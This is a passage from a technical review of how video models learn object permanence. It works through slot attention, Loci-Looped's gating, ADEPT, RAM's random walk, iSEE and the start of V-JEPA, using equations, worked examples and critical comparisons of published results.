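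When a ball goes behind a wall and comes back out, XPL draws a hidden cube that the ball could have hit, even if the wall never rises to show one. In some of the scenes with falling cubes, two cubes drop behind the wall, but three are there when it rises. XPL correctly draws the third cube behind the wall from the beginning. This is one of the easier inferences, because the cube is visible at the end and stays still until then. The cubes are poorly rendered. Either averaging over several possible positions or a weak decoder could blur them, and it is unclear from the pictures which is responsible.

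When a ball rolls behind a wall with a window, XPL produces a picture of a single ball crossing from one side to the other, whether or not the video shows the ball in the window. If the window stays empty, the picture doesn't match the video, and XPL can use the mismatch as a sign that something impossible has happened.

XPL's most informative failure involves a collision. A ball rolls behind the wall from the left, a ball of another colour comes out on the right, and the wall stays down. XPL correctly infers that the second ball was behind the wall all along. The first ball should stop when it hits the second, but in XPL's reconstruction it keeps moving. The dynamics model had many chances to learn this rule from training scenes without a wall, where such collisions are fully visible. When the wall rises at the end, XPL reconstructs the collision accurately.

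The difference probably arises because the first Transformer always had the stopped ball's final position during training and could work backwards from it. Here that position is missing. XPL also cannot correct the path afterwards, because its first Transformer produces the hidden positions in a single pass. Riochet and colleagues' program instead adjusts its hidden positions to fit the learned physics for each new video.

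## Training slots to replace missing observations with predictions: Loci-Looped

XPL's input includes a mask for every object, and an empty mask marks the frames in which XPL has to infer the object. A model that finds objects for itself has no such signal, so it has to determine from the pixels whether a slot's object is still in view. It then either updates the slot from the new frame or relies on the information the slot already held. Most slot models skip this step and update every slot from every frame.

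### How slot attention overwrites a hidden object

The method that Locatello and colleagues introduced normalises twice. If m(k, n) is the match between slot k and patch n, then

a(k, n) = exp m(k, n) / Σⱼ exp m(j, n)

w(k, n) = a(k, n) / Σᵢ a(k, i)

Here a is a slot's share of a patch, and w is the weight obtained by rescaling that share. The rescaling gives even a hidden object's slot a full-strength update. A small recurrent network combines the average of the patch embeddings, weighted by w, with the slot's old value. Locatello and colleagues found averaging more stable than summing. With averaging, a ball covering one patch can also change its slot as strongly as a wall covering fifty.

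Suppose there are two slots and three patches. In one frame, a red ball covers the middle patch and a grey screen covers the other two. In the next frame, the screen covers all three.

| Frame | Slot | Shares of the three patches | Sum | Weights after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball visible | Ball | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Ball visible | Screen | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.48, 0.05, 0.48 |
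| Ball hidden | Ball | 0.02, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Ball hidden | Screen | 0.98, 0.94, 0.98 | 2.90 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 |

The ball slot's share of the patches falls to a tenth of what it was, but its weights still add up to one. If the embeddings record redness as 1 for the ball and 0 for the screen, and the patches' positions as 1, 2 and 3, the redness in the slot's update drops from 0.90 to 0 while the average position stays at 2. The update therefore describes a grey object where the ball vanished. In the next frame, the slot matches the screen better and gets a larger share of the screen's patches.

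The recurrent network could learn to ignore such updates, but rescaling has removed the clearest sign of a weak match. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSA* that the damage builds up because each update starts from a slot that earlier updates have already altered. When the object returns, its old slot no longer matches it, and another slot represents it instead.

One remedy is to weaken the update when the match is poor. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by the square root of the original share and doesn't rescale again. In the example, the ball slot's weights add up to 0.88 while the ball is visible and 0.20 once it is hidden. Nguyen and colleagues instead train a network to give each slot an activation score between 0 and 1, and mix the updated slot with the previous one in that proportion. The score also limits how much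 the slot contributes to reconstructing the frame, since training could otherwise use even a frozen slot to help draw whatever is visible.

When the score is zero, the slot does not change. This preserves the ball's colour and shape, but if the ball keeps rolling behind the screen, the slot still represents it at the point where it vanished. When an observation is missing, Loci-Looped uses a prediction of the slot's next state instead of a copy of its last state.

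### Two codes and a gate for each slot

Loci-Looped (Traub et al., posted in 2023 and published in 2024) extends Loci, the model in *Learning What and Where* (2022). Both models give each slot its own copy of a convolutional encoder instead of using slot attention. The encoder processes the whole frame along with the slot's prediction of its object's position and appearance. Loci still has a weakness similar to that of slot attention, because its encoder computes a new state for every slot even when the object isn't visible in the frame.

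Loci-Looped processes each frame in four steps:

1. The encoder produces two codes for each slot. The Gestalt code describes the object's shape and surface, and the position code gives its coordinates, its size and a priority that helps determine which object is in front.
2. A gate mixes these codes with the ones predicted from the previous frame.
3. The transition module predicts the next codes. Its recurrent layers model how each object moves, and attention between the slots models how objects affect one another.
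4. The decoder draws each object from its predicted codes and combines the drawings with a picture of the empty background to predict the next frame.

The gate's update is

G = α_G · G̃ + (1 − α_G) · Ĝ

P = α_P · P̃ + (1 − α_P) · P̂

where G and P are the Gestalt and position codes, a tilde marks the encoder's observation, and a hat marks the prediction. Each slot has its own two values of α in every frame. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted state with a noisy measurement.

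A small network computes α from the observed codes, the predicted codes, the previous position and an estimate of how much of the object is hidden. The decoder provides this estimate by drawing two masks, one for the pixels where the object is visible and one for those it would cover if it were alone against the background. If the first mask has 20 pixels and the second has 100, the estimate is 80%.

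The network's output z becomes α = max(0, tanh z), so α can be exactly zero. This matters if, for example, a ball moving 10 pixels a frame disappears at x=100, and the transition module always adds 10 to its position while the encoder keeps returning x=100, where it last found the ball.

| α | Position after 1 hidden frame | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 137 | 159 |
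| 0.3 | 107 | 119 | 123 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The predicted ball keeps its speed when the gate is closed, but with α at 0.3 it never gets past x=124, however long the ball stays hidden. The transition module has to keep the ball's velocity in its recurrent memory, because the position code doesn't include velocity and the module receives no list of earlier positions.

### The loss and what closes the gate

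The training loss has five main terms:

L = L_next + 0.33 L_recon + 0.1 L_gestalt + 0.01 L_position + 0.000005 N_open

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L_next | Pixel error in the predicted next frame |
| L_recon | Pixel error in the current frame when decoded from the encoder's own codes |
| L_gestalt | Change in each object's decoded appearance from one frame to the next |
| L_position | Squared change in each position code from one frame to the next |
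| N_open | Number of gates with α above zero |

N_open encourages the gates to close by penalizing every open gate equally, whether α is 0.01 or 0.9, so opening a gate only slightly doesn't reduce the penalty. Training also adds random noise to z, which pushes the gates towards being either clearly open or fully closed. A closed gate stops the next-frame error from reaching the encoder, so L_recon is used to keep the encoder accurate.

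While a ball is fully behind a screen, L_next gives no information about where it is. The penalty on open gates compensates by making the model learn to predict the paths of visible objects. If the gate closes while a ball is in plain view, the model has to predict the ball's path without using observations of it, and the prediction can be checked against the next frame. Traub and colleagues describe these periods as simulated occlusions. The model can then apply what it has learned to objects behind a screen, and their reappearance provides a further check. In the trained model, predictions supplied 99.2% of the state of hidden objects on average, and 91.1% of the state of visible ones.

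Results with different penalty weights support this explanation. After 300,000 updates, 77.1% of slots successfully tracked their objects with a weight of 0.00005, 54.5% with 0.000005, and none with 0.0000005. The strongest penalty also gave the least accurate reconstructions, because the model used less information from the frame. In separate runs, removing L_recon lowered successful tracking from 96.0% to 70.5%.

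L_position is lowest when objects stand still, so it has the side effect of discouraging motion, and no pixel error counteracts this while an object is hidden. But the loss has a small weight, and the model evidently learned to continue motion anyway.

The training introduces these tasks gradually:

| Updates | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30,000 | Only the pixels that differ from the background picture |
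| 30,000 to 60,000 | The whole frame, with the background gradually blended in and one slot at a time seeking new objects |
| 60,000 to 1,150,000 | The whole frame, with the gates switched on |

The encoder and decoder can therefore represent visible objects before predictions begin to replace observations. From the second phase on, once a slot has found an object, the program also marks that slot as occupied for the rest of the video. This hand-coded rule adds a little persistence because the program won't assign the slot to a new object, but it doesn't make the slot retain information about its original object.

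### ADEPT, which has permanence built in

The main experiments use scenes from ADEPT, a system and dataset that Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) presented in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*. Training covers only the ADEPT system's perception, not its memory of objects. A supervised network separates the objects in each frame and estimates their location, velocity, rotation and size. The system represents screens as thin boxes and everything else as ellipsoids, so it can handle unfamiliar shapes.

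A physics engine then simulates the objects forward in time. An object that goes behind a screen continues to exist because the engine doesn't delete objects when they are hidden. ADEPT uses a particle filter, which keeps many possible versions of the scene, each with a weight, and raises the weights of those that fit the next frame. It can therefore represent several possible hidden states, whereas Loci-Looped carries only one state per slot. With very low probability, the engine also lets an object appear, disappear or change its velocity without a physical cause. Otherwise, no version of the scene could account for an impossible event, and the filter would fail.

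ADEPT's surprise score is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what it then observed. Smith and colleagues tested it on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, comparing impossible videos with matched possible ones. ADEPT gave the impossible video the higher score in 79% of pairs, compared with 63% for the best of three networks without explicit object representations. When an object vanished behind a screen, ADEPT was right in 83% of pairs, while the three networks were at or near chance. On a smaller set of 64 videos rated by 60 people, ADEPT came close to human accuracy in six of the eight scenarios.

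One of ADEPT's mistakes shows the limits of built-in physics. In a video where an object had apparently passed through a solid wall, ADEPT's network correctly located it on the far side. But this was close to the object's expected position, so the filter treated the difference as a measurement error and kept the object on the near side.

### Tracking objects behind a screen

Traub and colleagues used only the videos from ADEPT. They trained Loci-Looped on the training videos and tested it on 35 others in which one or two objects cross behind a large screen and come out on the other side. The objects were hidden for 10.3 frames on average, a quarter of the time they were in the scene.

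The tracking error is the distance between the estimated and true positions, as a percentage of the image diagonal, averaged over visible and hidden frames. Tracking counts as successful if the slot had found its object before the occlusion and is within 10% of it when the object leaves the scene. MOTA, a standard tracking score, subtracts missed objects, false detections and identity switches from a perfect score of 1, and can be negative.

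| Model | Mean error | Successful slots | MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.84 |
| Loci-Looped, gate set by visibility | 7.7% | 43.6% | 0.64 |
| Loci-Looped, trained without the gate | 12.4% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Loci | 12.5% | 38.4% | −1.34 |
| G-SWM | 26.8% | 7.1% | 0.23 |
| SAVi | 26.7% | 3.2% | −0.67 |

An error of 2.6% is about 15 pixels in a 480-by-320 image. The version trained without the gate is the most informative comparison because it shows that the rest of the design was not enough. Its MOTA is still fairly high because a different slot usually picks up the object when it reappears, and MOTA counts that as a single switch.

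For the second row, Traub and colleagues replaced the trained model's learned α with the visible fraction of the object. The drop suggests that the learned gate does more than detect occlusion. But the model wasn't trained with this rule, and one that was might do better.

The comparison with SAVi, a slot-attention model for video, is weaker. Traub and colleagues trained SAVi at 64-by-64 pixels on six-frame clips, which are too short to contain a whole typical occlusion. They trained Loci-Looped on 41 frames and eventually at a much higher resolution. They also report no straight-line baseline, which would be strong in scenes where objects move at constant speed.

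### Interrupting the input

Traub and colleagues tested the effect of blackouts, which hide every object at once, on CLEVRER's videos of colliding objects. In both training and testing, they gave each frame after the tenth a 20% chance of being replaced by a black one. They measured how well the predicted masks matched the true objects with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping of pixels and 1 for a perfect one.

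| Model | Index with black input | Index with visible input |
|---|---|---|
| Loci-Looped | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gate set by visibility | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Trained without the gate | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| SAVi | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Loci-Looped performed almost as well when the input was missing as when it was visible. With visible input, SAVi's predicted images had a slightly lower pixel error, but Loci-Looped's scored better on two measures of visual similarity.

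These blackouts are easier than occlusions in two ways. If each frame goes black independently, an interruption lasts only 1.25 frames on average. More importantly, only the input goes black in training, while the target is still the real next frame, so the loss corrects the predicted position of every visible object throughout the blackout. An object behind a screen is missing from the target too, so the loss can't correct its position this way.

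In a longer test with three bouncing balls, Loci-Looped received ten frames and then only black input. Over the next ten frames, its summed position error was 0.17 when the balls could collide, compared with 0.24 for G-SWM, an earlier model that predicts video object by object. When the balls moved on separate planes and couldn't collide, G-SWM did better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.20 for Loci-Looped.

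### When an object fails to return

In 11 further ADEPT videos, two objects go behind the screen but only one comes out. Later the screen falls over and reveals that the other is gone. Traub and colleagues measured surprise separately for each slot, as the average squared pixel error over the area where the slot predicted its object would be visible. They counted only slots that had tracked their objects successfully.

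Surprise was higher for vanished objects than for returning ones, both when the object should have reappeared (p = 0.047) and when the screen fell (p < 0.001). The first result is weak because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give p = 0.094. Traub and colleagues also appear to have pooled slots from three trained networks that processed the same videos, so the measurements are not fully independent.

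The masks provide better evidence that the model predicted the object's return. Around the time the vanished object should have reappeared, its predicted visible area grew in step with the visibility of objects that did return (r = 0.94), so Loci-Looped was starting to draw it at about the right moment. When the object did not appear, the model tended to place it behind the screen and keep it there until the screen fell. No training video contained an object that stayed behind a screen permanently.

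### Whether Loci-Looped was the first

Traub and colleagues call Loci-Looped the first self-supervised, interpretable model to learn object permanence directly from video. Becker, Traub and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in *Developing Object Permanence from Videos* but add that training is unsupervised "except that the background of each scene is provided".

The background picture fills in the parts of the frame without objects. In the first training phase, the program also subtracts it from each frame to find the pixels that belong to objects, and places the slots where the errors at those pixels are largest. The subtraction in effect gives the program a mask of the whole foreground, although the mask doesn't separate one object from another. Loci-Looped therefore had help learning to find visible objects, but it learned to follow hidden ones without any information about where they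 were.

Loci-Looped's claim to be first is harder to defend. *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization* (van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a model trained on raw video without labels. The model gives each object its own representation, which a network can turn back into a picture, and van Steenkiste and colleagues report that it can handle occlusion in simple videos of bouncing balls with an invisible curtain. Loci-Looped's advance was to follow objects behind a screen in more realistic rendered scenes, with a position code that researchers can read directly. The code still needs some interpretation, because in the bouncing-ball videos it marked the top edge of each ball. Traub and colleagues therefore used the centre of the object's mask instead.

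Loci-Looped also needs a background picture, which limits where it works. *Learning What and Where* named the restriction to fixed backgrounds and cameras as Loci's main limitation, and Becker and colleagues report the same restriction for Loci-Looped. On their project page, Traub and colleagues show Loci-Looped tracking real cars through occlusions, but they give no measurements. Paudel and colleagues later found that it performed much worse than iSEE on LA-CATER, even though they supplied the background.

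## Training on the place where objects reappear

Loci-Looped learns about motion mainly from visible objects, and an object's reappearance only adds to the pixel error of a later frame. RAM and iSEE instead use the place where the object reappears as the training target, so an error there changes the model's estimates for the earlier frames in which the object was hidden.

### RAM's random walk

RAM represents a hidden object's location as a probability for every patch of the image, and it models the object's movement as a random walk. From one frame to the next, a network computes how likely the object is to move from each patch to each nearby patch, and the program uses these results to update the probabilities.

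Tokmakov and colleagues adapted the method from the Contrastive Random Walk, which Jabri, Owens and Efros introduced in 2020. That earlier method matches patches by appearance, so it loses an object as soon as something covers it. RAM compares patches of a memory instead. A recurrent network updates a grid of embeddings with each new frame, so a patch's embedding can still carry information about an object that is no longer visible. The probability of moving from patch i in one frame to patch j in the next is

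A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · qⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ · qₖ / 0.1)

where q is a patch's embedding, computed from the memory, and qᵢ · qⱼ measures how similar two embeddings are. For each frame in which the object is visible, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the walk gives to the object's labelled position. Hidden frames add nothing to the loss.

Suppose each frame has three patches in a row. An object is visible on the first patch in frame 1, hidden in frame 2, and visible on the third patch in frame 3. At each step, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the object moving one patch to the right and 0.2 to it staying put.

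| Frame | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, object visible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, object hidden | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3, object visible again | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The loss in the third frame is −ln 0.64 = 0.446. If training raises the probability of moving right to 0.9, the probability of the third patch becomes 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.211. The object can reach the third patch only through the second, so training also raises the probability that it was on the second patch while hidden, although no label gives that position.

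With another hidden frame, several routes become possible. The object may move twice and then wait on the third patch (probability 0.64), or it may wait on the first or second patch (0.128 each). The loss depends only on the total, 0.896, so it can't determine when the object moved. Tokmakov and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the video often doesn't show when the object moved either. In one simulated street scene, a yellow car starts to turn right just before an ambulance hides it. RAM's probabilities form two peaks, one for a car that drives straight on and one for a car that completes the turn. A model trained on squared error would tend to put the car between them.

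RAM's street version has another loss term, which penalises the model for assigning any probability to a hidden object sharing its centre with a visible one. Tokmakov and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden object may be there. But a tracker that puts a pedestrian at the centre of a van can mistake the van for the pedestrian, and the penalty raised RAM's tracking score on simulated driving videos from 70.2 to 72.0. The researchers turned the penalty off for LA-CATER, where RAM has to locate a sphere under a cone.

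### How much of RAM's accuracy is learned

Shamsian and colleagues' LA-CATER test compares a predicted box with the target's amodal box, which surrounds the whole object, including the parts the camera can't see. The score, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With a static camera, RAM averaged 79.3% for occluded spheres, 82.2% for contained ones and 63.3% for carried ones, compared with 78.9%, 76.8% and 56.0% for OPNet, which trains on the hidden positions.

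But RAM predicts only a centre, and a hand-written rule turns it into a box. If an object was still when it disappeared and its predicted centre later moves, the program assumes that a container is carrying it and places the box under the nearest visible object. Tokmakov and colleagues report results with and without this rule for the moving camera:

| Model | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|
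| OPNet | 69.3% | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| OPNet with the rule | 64.4% | 46.9% | 41.6% |
| RAM without the rule | 55.5% | 40.1% | 34.4% |
| RAM with the rule | 62.5% | 55.1% | 51.8% |

Much of RAM's precision on carried spheres therefore comes from the rule, but the random walk still learns roughly where they go. When any IoU above 0.1 counts as correct, RAM without the rule scores 76.7% on these spheres, compared with 48.0% for OPNet.

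RAM scored 75.7 for tracking on KITTI's real driving videos, while PermaTrack, which learned from simulated hidden positions, scored 70.5. The gap was larger for people (64.0 against 56.3) than for cars (87.5 against 84.7).

### From SlotContrast to iSEE

RAM needs boxes and identities on the visible frames to determine where a walk starts and ends and whether the same object came back. iSEE has to get this information from its own slots. It starts from SlotContrast, a model trained to keep each slot on one object (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024, *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*).

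SlotContrast reconstructs the patch embeddings of each frame and adds a contrastive loss, which for one slot is

ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(s, s⁺) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(s, s⁻) / 0.1) ]

Here s is the slot in one frame, s⁺ is the same slot in the next frame, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The sum runs over the other slots, s⁻, from every video in the training batch. The loss is low when a slot is more similar to its own next state than to any other slot.

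On 60 rendered videos in which an object disappears completely and returns, the overlap between SlotContrast's predicted masks and the true masks was 21%, compared with 16% without the contrastive loss. Manasyan and colleagues report that long full occlusions still cause failures. One likely reason is that the loss compares only neighbouring frames, so a slot can gradually switch from representing a ball to representing a screen with little penalty. On a similar set of 53 videos, Tran and colleagues measured 21.6% for SlotContrast and 30.1% for their own model, which gives each slot a second state that changes more slowly.

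Paudel and colleagues divide each of iSEE's 64-number slots into 60 numbers for appearance and four for position. The appearance part uses patch embeddings from a version of DINOv2 without its positional encoding, the component that marks where each patch lies in the image. The position part uses only the patches' coordinates. A slot's match with a patch is the sum of an appearance match and a position match, so a red ball's slot best matches a red patch near where the ball should be.

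The contrastive loss applies only to the appearance part of the slot, because it would otherwise push objects in the same place to have different position codes. When Paudel and colleagues applied it to the whole slot, the score for locating hidden objects fell from 30.1% to 13.0% in a version without the walker.

### Detecting disappearance and return

iSEE infers that an object is hidden from a drop in its slot's share of the patches. The usual rescaling removes this signal, so iSEE uses the shares before rescaling. Slots differ in how large their shares usually are, so the program divides each slot's current value by that slot's own highest earlier value in the clip.

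It does this with two measurements. The first is the slot's highest average share over a 3-by-3 block of patches near where the slot last tracked its object. When this falls below half its earlier peak, the program holds the slot. A measurement over the whole frame would be unreliable here, because a slot that has jumped onto the screen still gets a large share of some patches. The second measurement is the average of the slot's four largest shares anywhere in the frame, since the object may reappear somewhere else. The program releases the slot once this average exceeds 90% of its earlier peak.

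The earlier example of a red ball behind a grey screen shows the effect, if a single patch stands in for both averages:

| What the camera sees | Ball slot's largest share | Ratio to its earlier peak | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball | 0.90 | – | Updated |
| Only the screen | 0.06 | 0.07 | Held |
| The edge of the ball | 0.60 | 0.67 | Still held |
| The whole ball again | 0.85 | 0.94 | Updated |

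Let u be 1 when the slot is held and 0 otherwise. The rule is

u_t = 1 if u_{t−1} = 0 and the local ratio is below 0.5,
or if u_{t−1} = 1 and the whole-frame ratio is below 0.9; otherwise u_t = 0

a_t = (1 − u_t) ã_t + u_t a_{t−1}

p_t = (1 − u_t) p̃_t + u_t p̂_t

where a is appearance and p is position. As in Loci-Looped's equations, a tilde marks a value computed from the current frame and a hat marks a prediction. While the ball is hidden, its slot therefore keeps the ball's last appearance, but its position continues to change. A further condition prevents a hold from starting while the local measurement is rising sharply.

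The rule has no trained parameters, and the program applies it only after the slots have been trained. Paudel and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.5 and 0.9 or report results for other values. They also use a distance limit to discard some of the walker's training examples, and they set it to 0.35 for the static camera and 0.6 for the moving one. iSEE's training losses use no labels, but these settings could still reflect labelled data if the researchers chose them by comparing test or validation scores. Tokmakov and colleagues say they chose RAM's thresholds on validation sets.

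A model can also learn when to hold a slot. Nguyen and colleagues do this with an activation score, penalising the average activation so that slots switch off when not needed. Without this penalty, the model updates every slot all the time. They tested it on OVIS, a set of crowded real videos up to 500 frames long, using HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines finding objects with keeping their identities. For objects that disappeared for more than 20 frames, their model scored 23.7 and SlotContrast 2.8. For objects that never disappeared, the scores were 36.6 and 5.1, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than remembering hidden objects. Their method freezes position as well as appearance, and nobody has compared it with iSEE on the same videos.

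### Training the walker

iSEE's predicted position comes from a small network with about 60,000 parameters, which Paudel and colleagues call the walker. They train it after the slots, which they freeze. Like RAM, it moves probability from patch to patch according to how similar their embeddings are. It starts at the hidden object's last clear position and follows whatever is visible there. If a cone has just covered a ball, the walker follows the cone, which is the right thing to do when the cone carries the ball away.

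Following the visible surface would not help with a ball that rolls behind a stationary screen, because the walker would stay on the screen where the ball vanished. The embeddings also include a recurrent memory of earlier frames, which could carry information about the ball's speed. Paudel and colleagues report no results for a version without this memory, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

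The walker's loss is

L_walk = −(1 + h) log Σₙ π(n) · N(p_return; p(n), σ²)

Here h is the number of hidden frames, and π(n) is the probability that the walk ends at patch n. The position p(n) is where the slot would be if its object had moved from the starting patch to patch n, and p_return is the slot's position just after the program releases it. N is a bell curve with a learned width σ, so a walk that ends close to the right place gets partial credit. The factor 1 + h gives long occlusions more weight, so an error after ten hidden frames counts 11 times as much as the same error after none.

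RAM's training target comes from a label, whereas iSEE's comes from its own slot. If that slot has switched to another object, the walker trains on the wrong object's position. Before the walker was added, the target object returned to its original slot after 82.0% of the occlusions in the LA-CATER test. If the training clips were similar, a noticeable share of the walker's training targets may have been wrong.

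Training also uses artificial occlusions of visible objects, up to eight per clip. The program picks stretches with substantial motion five times as often as others, which makes the walker less likely to learn to always stay in place.

### Two measures of success

Paudel and colleagues measure localisation as the share of hidden frames in which the predicted box's IoU with the amodal box exceeds a threshold, averaged over five thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30. The measure is lenient, since a box of the right size that is off by half its width has an IoU of 0.33 and passes all five thresholds. A box that is off by 80% of its width still passes the lowest. They avoid higher thresholds because iSEE's boxes come from a coarse grid of 37 by 37 patches. Even on the last visible frame before an occlusion, only 29.7% of the boxes had an IoU above 0.5.

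The other measure, return to the same slot, is the share of occlusions after which the target is in the same slot as before. The slot with the most attention on the target's visible pixels counts as holding it. This measure uses only the frames just before and after the occlusion, so a model can score well without representing where the object was while hidden.

The table shows localisation on LA-CATER. "Frozen slot" means an iSEE slot whose position stays where the target was last seen.

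| Model | Static: occluded | Contained | Carried | Moving: occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 73.8% | 86.7% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 81.1% |
| iSEE | 80.5% | 84.2% | 78.7% | 54.4% | 51.6% | 46.3% |
| Frozen slot | 57.8% | 56.8% | 41.9% | 51.4% | 32.2% | 13.6% |
| Loci-Looped | 56.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 49.5% | 51.8% | 37.9% |
| SlotContrast | 8.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

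With a static camera, iSEE scored 80.9% over all hidden frames, close to RAM's 85.0%. Paudel and colleagues left out RAM's hand-written box rule, so this compares what the two systems learned. iSEE scored higher than RAM on occluded spheres. Its advantage over the frozen slot was largest for carried spheres, where the last visible position is least useful. The advantage also grew with the length of the occlusion, from about 13 points for the shortest occlusions to 28 for the longest.

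The frozen slot would do better on a typical sample of LA-CATER, because Paudel and colleagues left out most of the occlusions in which the target barely moved.

A stronger comparison would be a program that follows the nearest visible object once the target disappears. Shamsian and colleagues tested one, and it averaged 55.9% IoU on carried spheres, almost the same as OPNet's 56.0%. Paudel and colleagues don't report this comparison, so iSEE's walker may have learned little more than to follow the container. That is a narrower skill than predicting hidden motion in general, though learning it from unlabelled video is still an achievement.

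SlotContrast's very low localisation scores also need care. Its slots have no separate position code, so Paudel and colleagues estimate position from the whole slot with a linear formula. When they added the hold rule to SlotContrast, the target returned to its slot after 77.6% of occlusions, but localisation over all frames, including the visible ones, was only 22.9%. The formula evidently works poorly even when the object is in view. Return to the same slot is therefore the fairer comparison:

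| Model | Static: up to 1 second | Over 4.2 seconds | Moving: up to 1 second | Over 4.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 90.2% | 88.7% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| iSEE | 95.1% | 77.5% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| Loci-Looped | 53.1% | 25.4% | 39.5% | 21.1% |
| SlotContrast | 63.4% | 23.9% | 30.2% | 13.7% |

### What each part of iSEE contributes

Paudel and colleagues added iSEE's parts to SlotContrast one at a time and tested each version with the static camera.

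| Version | Returned to the same slot | Localisation while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2% | 6.6% |
| With the hold rule | 77.6% | 19.6% |
| With separate appearance and position | 71.0% | 6.9% |
| With embeddings free of positional encoding | 82.0% | 30.1% |
| With the walker (full iSEE) | 86.3% | 80.9% |

Most of the improvement in identity comes from the hold rule, which needs no training. Separating appearance from position makes both scores worse at first, because ordinary DINOv2 embeddings bring position back into the appearance part.

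The walker improves localisation by about 25 points over freezing the position part. The last step shows a larger gain of 50 points because, without the walker, the position part keeps responding to whatever is visible and drifts away from the hidden object. Freezing it gives about 55%, judging by the frozen slot's scores for occlusions of different lengths.

### Why iSEE loses objects

iSEE's localisation drops sharply when the camera moves, although RAM's doesn't. A moving camera therefore doesn't make the task impossible for a random walk. Paudel and colleagues trace the drop to the slots, which separate the objects less cleanly in these videos and return to fewer targets. A slot that isn't on the target when the target disappears can't follow it afterwards, however good the walker is. RAM avoids much of this problem because its training labels show it what counts as an object.

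The program can also fail when objects look alike, because it releases a slot when anything in the frame matches that slot well enough, even a similar object that was in view all along. In two of Paudel and colleagues' moving-camera examples, the program releases the slot while the target is still hidden, and the slot attaches to another object. The position match should make this less likely, but only if the walker's estimate is roughly right.

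Both problems are worse in real traffic, where the camera moves and many cars look alike. On KITTI, cars returned to their original slot after 15 of 31 occlusions with iSEE (48.4%), 9 with SlotContrast (29.0%) and 27 with RAM (87.1%), so iSEE's lead over SlotContrast is only six occlusions. The occlusions lasted at most 2.2 seconds, and the test used an enlarged crop around each car instead of the full frame. KITTI has no labels for hidden cars, so there is no corresponding score for localisation.

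The walker can also fail when the slot is correct. Paudel and colleagues show cases in which it moves the wrong way, moves when the target is still, or stays still when the target moves, but they don't report how often each happens. RAM makes similar mistakes. It swaps the identities of three pedestrians whose boxes overlap, and it loses track of which cone hides the target when two cones cover two neighbouring spheres.

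### Objects that never return

An object that stays hidden until the training clip ends provides no target, just like one that never returns. Tokmakov and colleagues therefore extended RAM's clips on LA-CATER from 70 frames to 120.

The missing cases can also bias what a model learns from the others. Suppose 100 people walk behind a bus shelter. Seventy come out on the far side, and 30 wait behind it until the clip ends. Only the 70 reappear at a location the model can train on, and all of them kept walking. The model could become almost certain that a person behind a shelter keeps walking, when the correct probability is 70%. More video of the same kind would not help, because the people who wait would still be missing from the loss.

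When someone does not reappear when expected, the empty pavement is evidence that they have stopped, but neither loss uses this evidence directly. Neither loss penalizes a path that crosses open pavement, where the camera would have seen the person, as long as the path ends in the right place.

Neither system can represent an object that has ceased to exist. The probabilities in a random walk add up to one, so the walk always places the object somewhere in the image. RAM's program abandons a track when its highest probability falls too low, or after 16 hidden frames in driving videos and 300 on LA-CATER. iSEE has no time limit and holds a slot until something matches it again. RAM therefore uses hand-set limits to handle Gibson's distinction between hidden objects and ones that no longer exist, while iSEE doesn't make the distinction.

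## Training by predicting masked parts of natural video

RAM and iSEE both learn from an object's position when it reappears, so both need a box or a slot that marks the object. V-JEPA has neither. Its training program cuts video into small patches, masks most of them, and trains the model to predict their embeddings from the rest. No part of the model is reserved for an object, so V-JEPA will learn to remember hidden objects only if that helps it predict these embeddings.

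### How V-JEPA learns

In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) trained the first V-JEPA on about two million public videos, without text, labels or a pretrained image network. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) kept the method but used more than a million hours of video and an encoder with up to a billion parameters.

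The unit of input is a tubelet, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that spans two consecutive frames. Each tubelet becomes one token, the vector that a Transformer processes. Xie and Alanwar test V-JEPA 2 on windows of 32 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. Each window contains 16 pairs of frames, and each pair has 16 rows and 16 columns of patches, or 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 tokens in total. The training masks hide about 90% of the tokens on average, which would leave about 410 visible in a window of this size.

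Each training step has four parts:

1. The program removes the withheld tokens, and the encoder computes embeddings for the visible ones.
2. For each withheld tubelet, the program adds a mask token, a learned vector that carries the tubelet's position in the frame and in the clip.
3. The predictor, a smaller Transformer, uses the visible embeddings to turn each mask token into a predicted embedding.
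4. A second encoder processes the complete clip, and the loss compares its embeddings of the withheld tubelets with the predictions.

The loss is

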